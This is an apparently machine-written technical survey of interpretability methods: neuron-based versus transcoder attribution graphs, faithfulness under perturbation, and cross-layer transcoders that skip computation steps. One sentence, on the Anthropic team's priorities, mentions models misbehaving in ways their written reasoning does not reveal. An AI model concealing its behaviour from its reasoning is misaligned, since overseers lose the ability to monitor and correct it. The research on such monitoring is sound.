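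The researchers then had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested the descriptions in two ways. In the first test, another model used a description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text rarely resembles a neuron's usual inputs. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that the method could have repaired. Neither test shows that the descriptions fit weak activations.

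Earlier work mostly labelled neurons by the texts that activate them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what each neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It seems to mix unrelated subjects only if judged by its inputs. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

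Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Facts were still spread out, and making the model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons. But the neurons involved generally stood for related concepts, so a graph of them could be readable even if it was large.

A neuron with several roles is easier to interpret in an attribution graph than in a general description of the model, because the graph covers only one prompt and the edges into the neuron can show which role it has on that prompt. A researcher still has to check the role on every prompt, whereas a good transcoder feature should keep the same label across prompts.

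### How many neurons a graph would need

The main objection to the new work is that it keeps too many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that Tigges and colleagues still kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts at each layer for each token. They also left untouched a shared expert that runs on every token. The CLT for Qwen3-8B activates ten features per layer, so the neuron graph would have about 32 times as many nodes per layer, even without counting the shared expert. The comparison is rough because the models differ.

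The same post tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters and allowed each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, whose MLPs aren't divided into experts, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons needed per token grew about twentyfold. Since each node in a graph usually takes one backward pass, tracing every neuron that matters would take much more compute as models grow.

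Researchers also disagree about whether MLP neurons are in superposition. Turner, Wu and Batson (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, 2026) assume that each neuron activation contributes to several features, in ways that depend on context. Linsefors (*I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, 2026) argues that models store extra features in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, because superposition in both would cause too much interference. If so, it could be possible to interpret neurons one at a time, even if some of the weights between them reflect interference in the residual stream rather than useful connections.

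### What still has to be made linear

Using neurons instead of transcoder features removes the error terms but still requires freezing attention patterns and normalization denominators. With these frozen, the edges into a ReLU neuron sum exactly to its preactivation, as they do for a transcoder feature.

Many recent models use SwiGLU neurons, which multiply two quantities that both depend on the residual stream $x$:

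$$n_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i\cdot x)\,(u_i\cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$$

Here $g_i$ and $u_i$ are the neuron's two input vectors, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1. The SiLU factor is the neuron's gate. Suppose one source supplies all of $g_i\cdot x = 2$ and another supplies all of $u_i\cdot x = 3$. The neuron's activation is then 1.76 × 3 = 5.28, which neither source could have produced alone.

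If a researcher freezes the gate at 1.76, the activation becomes linear in the other factor. The graph then attributes all 5.28 to the source of $u_i\cdot x$ and doesn't show why the gate had that value, much as a graph with frozen attention doesn't show why a head attended to a token. Freezing only the sigmoid and halving the gradients at the multiplication attributes 2.64 to each source. The total is still correct, but the equal split is a convention. A transcoder avoids this choice because each feature has a single preactivation.

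Better transcoders and readable neurons are both meant to help explain a model by breaking it into understandable parts. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that this had historically been the main focus of Anthropic's interpretability team, but that its priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team now focuses more on work likely to help with AI safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring models for misbehaviour that their written reasoning doesn't reveal, and on describing model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

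## Can a model that matches every activation still show the wrong mechanism?

A local replacement model can match every activation on a prompt and still show the wrong mechanism. An account of a mechanism should predict how activations change when the model is perturbed, and a match on the unperturbed prompt doesn't test that. Ameisen and colleagues use the term *mechanistic faithfulness* for how closely the local replacement model's responses to perturbations agree with the original model's. Error nodes guarantee matching activations on the original prompt even if the transcoder has no active features, but they don't guarantee matching responses.

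### How a constant error misleads

Take one MLP and a per-layer transcoder. Let $m(x)$ be the MLP's output for the input $x$, $t(x)$ the reconstruction, and $e(x) = m(x) - t(x)$ the error. The local replacement model stores $e(x)$ and keeps using it when a perturbation moves the input to $x+\delta$. Its output then differs from the MLP's by

$$m(x+\delta) - \big(t(x+\delta) + e(x)\big) = e(x+\delta) - e(x)$$

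The mismatch therefore equals the change in the true error, so a large error causes no mismatch if it stays the same. A transcoder with no error on the prompt can still respond wrongly if its error then changes.

The table shows a mismatch in the two-token example. The first MLP again has two ReLU neurons, which read along (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.25). The embedding at A changes from (1, 2) to (2, 2).

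| At position A | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True MLP output | (2, 1) | (2, 1.5) |
| Reconstruction | (1.5, 1.5) | (2, 2) |
| True error | (0.5, −0.5) | (0, −0.5) |
| Local replacement model's MLP output | (2, 1) | (2.5, 1.5) |

The local replacement model gets the second coordinate right, but its first coordinate rises by 0.5 when the true one doesn't move.

When a small perturbation $\delta$ is added to the input, the resulting changes in the MLP's and transcoder's outputs differ by approximately $(J_m - J_t)\,\delta$, where the Jacobians $J_m$ and $J_t$ contain their respective slopes. Training compares only outputs, so it constrains the slopes indirectly. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) could replace part of an MLP's nonlinear computation with a linear approximation that is often correct.

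### Perturbing both models

Ameisen and colleagues measured faithfulness by applying the same perturbations to the 18-layer model and its local replacement model and comparing the results. They froze the attention patterns in both but allowed inactive features to become active.

They perturbed the model at a single token position in three ways: adding a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream, adding a random direction, or changing an upstream feature. They consider the last the most realistic, because a random direction may have little to do with the model's normal activity and the replacement is most sensitive to encoder vectors.

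At each later layer, the unperturbed activations were subtracted from the perturbed ones in both models, and the two differences were compared. One layer after the perturbation, their cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalized squared error was about 0.4. A cosine similarity of 1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

The two measures are related. If the replacement's response is $r$ times as long as the true one and their cosine similarity is $q$, the squared error as a share of the true response's squared length is

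$$1 + r^2 - 2rq$$

With $q = 0.8$ and $r = 1$, this gives an error of 0.4. The averages are therefore consistent with a response of about the right size that points about 37 degrees away from the true one. Predicting no response would give an error of 1, and a response three times the true length at the same angle would give an error of 5.2.

The two models' responses diverged over more layers. The direction of the response gradually became less accurate, while its size could become very wrong, possibly because of the frozen normalization denominators. Larger CLTs did slightly worse on direction and also worse on size. They had lower reconstruction error, which is a reason not to judge a CLT by that measure.

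PLTs weren't clearly more faithful than CLTs. Their cosine similarities were broadly the same. Their squared error was lower after one layer, but in the largest PLTs it grew slightly faster over the next several layers.

A graph can predict worse than the local replacement model behind it, because its edges don't include thresholds. *One Nonlinearity Left*, an undated blog post, tests this on a toy CLT with eight layers, 96 features per layer and no attention. When one early feature was suppressed, the cosine similarity between the graph's prediction and the toy's actual response was 0.997 after one layer, 0.796 after two and 0.483 after six. Freezing normalization in the toy itself raised the six-layer similarity only to 0.517. According to the post, most of the mismatch came from features crossing their thresholds, about 20 per layer. But the toy has no underlying model, and the replacement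 models of Ameisen and colleagues let features cross thresholds, so this result can't explain the drift in the 18-layer model.

### What an intervention can confirm

To check a graph, researchers change a feature in the underlying model. With a CLT, adding the feature's decoder vector at every layer could count its effect twice, because the MLP output it changes at layer 2 may help cause the MLP output it changes at layer 3. Ameisen and colleagues instead calculate the altered MLP outputs in advance, hold them fixed over a chosen range of layers, and let the later MLPs respond.

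They used this method on 20 prompts to switch off every feature in the graph and record the relative change in the features downstream. These changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the graph's influence scores, which add up all paths from one feature to another. A feature's influence on the logit also predicted how much switching it off would change the model's output, better than the direct edge or the feature's activation strength did.

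A Spearman correlation compares rankings, and the influence scores have no sign. The result therefore shows that graphs identify fairly well which features influence each other, but not that they predict the size or direction of the effect.

Some of the agreement is also automatic. Ameisen and colleagues warn that when attention patterns are frozen, an intervention is almost certain to confirm a direct edge, because the edge was calculated from the same decoder vectors, attention weights and encoder that carry the effect in the test. If the intervention range ends at the target's own layer, confirmation is guaranteed.

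Suppose a graph shows that feature A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a word. Suppressing A will weaken B whether or not the transcoder is faithful. We can test its faithfulness by checking whether C and the word's logit also fall, because that depends on how the underlying model's own MLPs respond to the change in B's input.

### Why case studies still succeed

Interventions in the case studies usually had the expected effects despite the poor predictions over many layers, but the case-study tests were much easier to pass. Researchers typically changed a whole group of related features at once and checked only whether later features and logits moved in the right direction. They also tried several layers and reported the one where the intervention had the largest effect.

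Ameisen and colleagues also had to use strong interventions, because setting a feature to zero often didn't change the prediction. Instead, they set it to a negative multiple of its original activation. In the "DAG" example, reversing the sign of the one feature for "say a word with A in second place" had little effect on the logit, but multiplying it by −5 did have an effect. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism.

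One case study shows both the success and the limits of such tests. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. In its graph, one path works out the last digit from 6 and 9, while others estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 weakened the later features on the last-digit path and left the size estimates mostly intact. The intervention did not set those later features directly, so the result could have contradicted the graph.

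The model then output 98, which would make sense if it had added 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model output 91. The graph had correctly separated the last digit from the size of the sum, but it didn't reliably predict the new digit.

### A transcoder that memorizes

In a real language model, nobody knows the true mechanism in full, so a failed prediction doesn't show exactly what the transcoder got wrong. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, a preliminary note from Anthropic, therefore used a network with a known solution. It replaces each entry of its input with its absolute value:

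$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

When the inputs were random, transcoders learned these same two features for each entry. Olah then made one input appear repeatedly in the training data. This input, $p$, was 1 in its first three entries and 0 elsewhere. With $p$ making up only 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that recognised $p$ and wrote $p$:

$$p\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x - b)$$

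The ordinary features for those three entries also changed to stay off when the input was $p$. The sparsity penalty led to this because the correct solution needs three active features for $p$, while the memorized one needs only one. Olah found that memorization depended on the product of $p$'s frequency and the penalty's strength.

Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$. For $p$, the feature's activation is 3 − 2 = 1, so the transcoder reproduces the output with zero error. If the first entry drops from 1 to 0.8, the true output in the first three entries becomes (0.8, 1, 1). The memorizing feature's activation falls to 0.8, and if the ordinary features stay off, the transcoder writes (0.8, 0.8, 0.8). The transcoder makes the second and third outputs depend on the first input, although the original network treats every entry separately.

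An attribution graph for $p$ would contain no error node to reveal this. A feature that memorizes a common phrase may be correct in a language model, since language models do memorize some text. In Olah's example, though, the original network did not treat $p$ specially.

Olah adds that a transcoder's mechanism can diverge only so far from the model's, because it has to predict the true state after each nonlinear step. Two sorting algorithms whose memory had to match after every step would probably be the same algorithm. A CLT's mechanism can diverge further, because its features can write to later MLP outputs without passing through the steps in between.

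### A CLT that skips a step

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this with a hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and the network has two MLP layers. The first has four neurons:

$$\begin{aligned} n_1 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), & n_2 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\\ n_3 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), & n_4 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1) \end{aligned}$$

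If a and b differ, either $n_1$ or $n_2$ is 1, and $n_3$ and $n_4$ do the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron, which combines the results:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(n_1+n_2+n_3+n_4-1)$$

It is 1 only if both XORs are true.

The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed both MLP outputs perfectly without activating any second-layer feature. Eight first-layer features formed a lookup table. Four each activated on one of the four inputs that make the whole formula true, and the other four detected that one of the XORs was false. These features wrote the final answer directly through their second-layer decoders.

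A graph from this CLT would show the answer coming straight from the inputs. The original network computes the XORs first, and cutting the connection between its two layers stops it from producing the answer. PLTs trained on the same network did capture this intermediate step, because their second-layer features take only the four intermediate values as input.

The CLT's training loss favors the shortcut because the sparsity penalty rises only slightly when a feature writes to more layers. Suppose a feature writes to one layer and the quantity inside the tanh is 2, so the penalty is $0.964\lambda$. Adding three decoders of the same length doubles the combined length, which raises that quantity to 4 and the penalty to $0.999\lambda$. A separate feature of the same strength in a later layer would add another $0.964\lambda$, about 27 times as much as the three decoders. In a CLT that keeps only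 the strongest features and has no sparsity penalty, adding decoders adds no penalty.

### Signs of the same shortcut in language models

If this incentive matters in language models, CLTs should do more of their computation in early layers than PLTs do. To test this, the researchers trained both kinds for GPT-2 small on 100 million tokens of web text, with 10,000 features per layer. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later ones. The PLTs, which they also trained jointly across layers, had similar numbers of active features in every layer.

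They then drew graphs for Gemma 2 2B, using a publicly available CLT and a set of PLTs. The prompts were memorized texts, sentences the researchers wrote, and passages from the internet. For each graph, they added up the positive contributions to the most likely next token, layer by layer. With PLTs, the total rose roughly in proportion to depth, whereas nearly all of the CLT's total came from features in the first two layers.

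Both results fit the prediction, but neither proves that the CLTs skip real steps. If many layers only strengthen an early feature, a CLT should represent this with that one feature, and its graphs would also concentrate in early layers. CLTs and PLTs also had similar cosine similarities in the perturbation tests on the 18-layer model, which doesn't suggest a large difference in faithfulness.

Gemma 2 2B has memorized the MIT licence, a standard software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The PLT graph contains features that promote any form of "sell" and others that respond to lists of present-tense verbs and promote more of them. The graph suggests that much of the prediction comes from general grammar and some from memorization.

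The verb-list features behaved as their label suggests. They were active at the expected place in 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and in none of 20 controls. Moderate negative steering made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell". The same intervention worked on a licence the researchers had invented, so the effect doesn't depend on memorized text.

They found no counterpart to these features in the CLT. Its graph connects the "sell" features mainly to early features for particular tokens, which suggests pure memorization. Given the steering results, the CLT probably missed something the model uses. But these results don't show that the sparsity penalty caused the omission, since any CLT misses some features. The PLTs could also have introduced steps that the model doesn't take when it recites the licence.

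CLTs don't always remove intermediate steps. The CLT graphs for "DAG" and 36 + 59 both contain several stages. In a graph for Gemma 2 2B, Lindsey and colleagues saw "Texas" features between "Dallas" and features that promote "Austin", as well as direct paths from Dallas to Austin. Such direct paths can be the model's own shortcuts or the transcoder's, and the graph alone can't show which.

### Which differences matter?

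CLTs omit some intermediate steps by design. Ameisen and colleagues chose them partly to collapse repeated amplification across layers into one feature, because they view those layers as carrying out a single step.

Amplification can also involve different features reinforcing each other. In the PLT graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the city and country features then strengthen each other over later layers. The CLT graph doesn't show this mutual reinforcement. Ameisen and colleagues accept that the CLT is unfaithful here if the reinforcement also happens in the underlying model.

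One way to distinguish the two situations is to compare the directions that layers read and write. A later layer that writes in the same direction as an earlier one may only be amplifying it. If it reads one direction and writes another nearly at right angles, it has probably computed something new. A stronger test is to block the later layer from reading the earlier layer's output. The result should then disappear if it depends on a real intermediate step, and survive if the layers contribute to it independently.

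Researchers also disagree about whether a skipped step matters if the outputs are right. One commenter on the Boolean study argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads a circuit to make wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the CLT on inputs other than 1 and −1. Georg Lange, a co-author of the study, replied that faithfulness is a stronger requirement. Two models could multiply numbers correctly in every case but have different circuits, because one uses repeated addition and the other uses the method taught in school.

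The Boolean network shows why the two standards can conflict. Four ReLU units can compute its answer in a single step:

$$\sum_{s=\pm1}\sum_{t=\pm1}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(s(a-b)+t(c-d)-3\big)$$

This formula agrees with the original for every input between −1 and 1, including the fractions that neither network was built for. It can fail outside that range. If a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the original gives 1 and the formula gives 0.

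The shortcut would still mislead someone who wanted to change the network. For a = c = 1 and b = d = −1, both versions give 1. If a researcher sets $n_1$ to zero, the original's answer falls to 0. The shortcut doesn't compute $n_1$, so it can't predict the effect of this edit. The importance of a skipped step therefore depends on whether the researcher wants to predict how the model responds to new inputs or to changes inside it.

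Olah distinguishes faithfulness from simplicity. A transcoder might describe the right mechanism in an unnecessarily complicated way, for example by using many separate features to approximate one continuous quantity. That description would be faithful but harder to understand.

Addition is difficult to classify. Lindsey and colleagues write that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. There is evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, but attribution graphs show lookup-table features, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. These features might be a fragmented description of the same computation or a different computation.

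Ameisen and colleagues give one reason to expect lookup tables in the underlying model as well. Let $u(x,y)$ be the preactivation of a neuron or feature that adds up separate inputs from two numbers. Then

$$u(1,4)+u(2,3)=u(1,3)+u(2,4)$$

If the neuron is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. So it can't detect "the sum is 5" in one step, and the model needs some intermediate features. This doesn't show that the CLT has found the ones the model uses.

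### Attempts to make transcoders more faithful

The most direct remedy is to train the slopes as well as the outputs. Olah tested a method called Jacobian matching, which adds the penalty

$$\|J_m-J_t\|_F^2 = \mathbb{E}_v\,\|J_m v-J_t v\|^2$$

The left side sums the squared differences between all the slopes, which would take an enormous amount of computation for a real MLP. The right side estimates the same quantity from random vectors $v$ whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. In the absolute-value model, this removed the memorizing feature, but the ordinary features for the repeated input remained slightly distorted.

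The method also has problems. A transcoder could satisfy the penalty by adding barely active features with large weights, which correct the slopes but contribute little to the output. Matching the slopes perfectly may also be undesirable. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also help represent other things, Olah expects the Jacobian to contain one large component for that feature and nine small ones that are only side effects of superposition. Olah tried the method only in the toy model.

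The Boolean study favours changing the sparsity penalty for CLTs so that it adds up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors instead of taking the length of their combination. The study had not tested this, but someone who tried it on CLTs for Qwen 3 reported that the distribution of active features across layers changed little and that the decoder lengths became more varied, which made training harder to tune.

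Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. With a five-layer limit, an 80-layer model would need about 400 decoder matrices, compared with 3,240 for a full CLT. A feature could still skip steps within its five layers, and it could no longer represent a concept that persists through the whole network. Lindsey and colleagues list such a limit as an open question, mainly as a way to reduce the resources a CLT needs.

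They did test whether training the transcoders to match the underlying model's final predictions would help. On GPT-2, this reduced the KL divergence, which measures how much the two models' predictions differ, from 0.33 to 0.20. But the graphs' replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705, so the replacement's predictions became more accurate copies of the model's without the graphs explaining more of how the model produced them.
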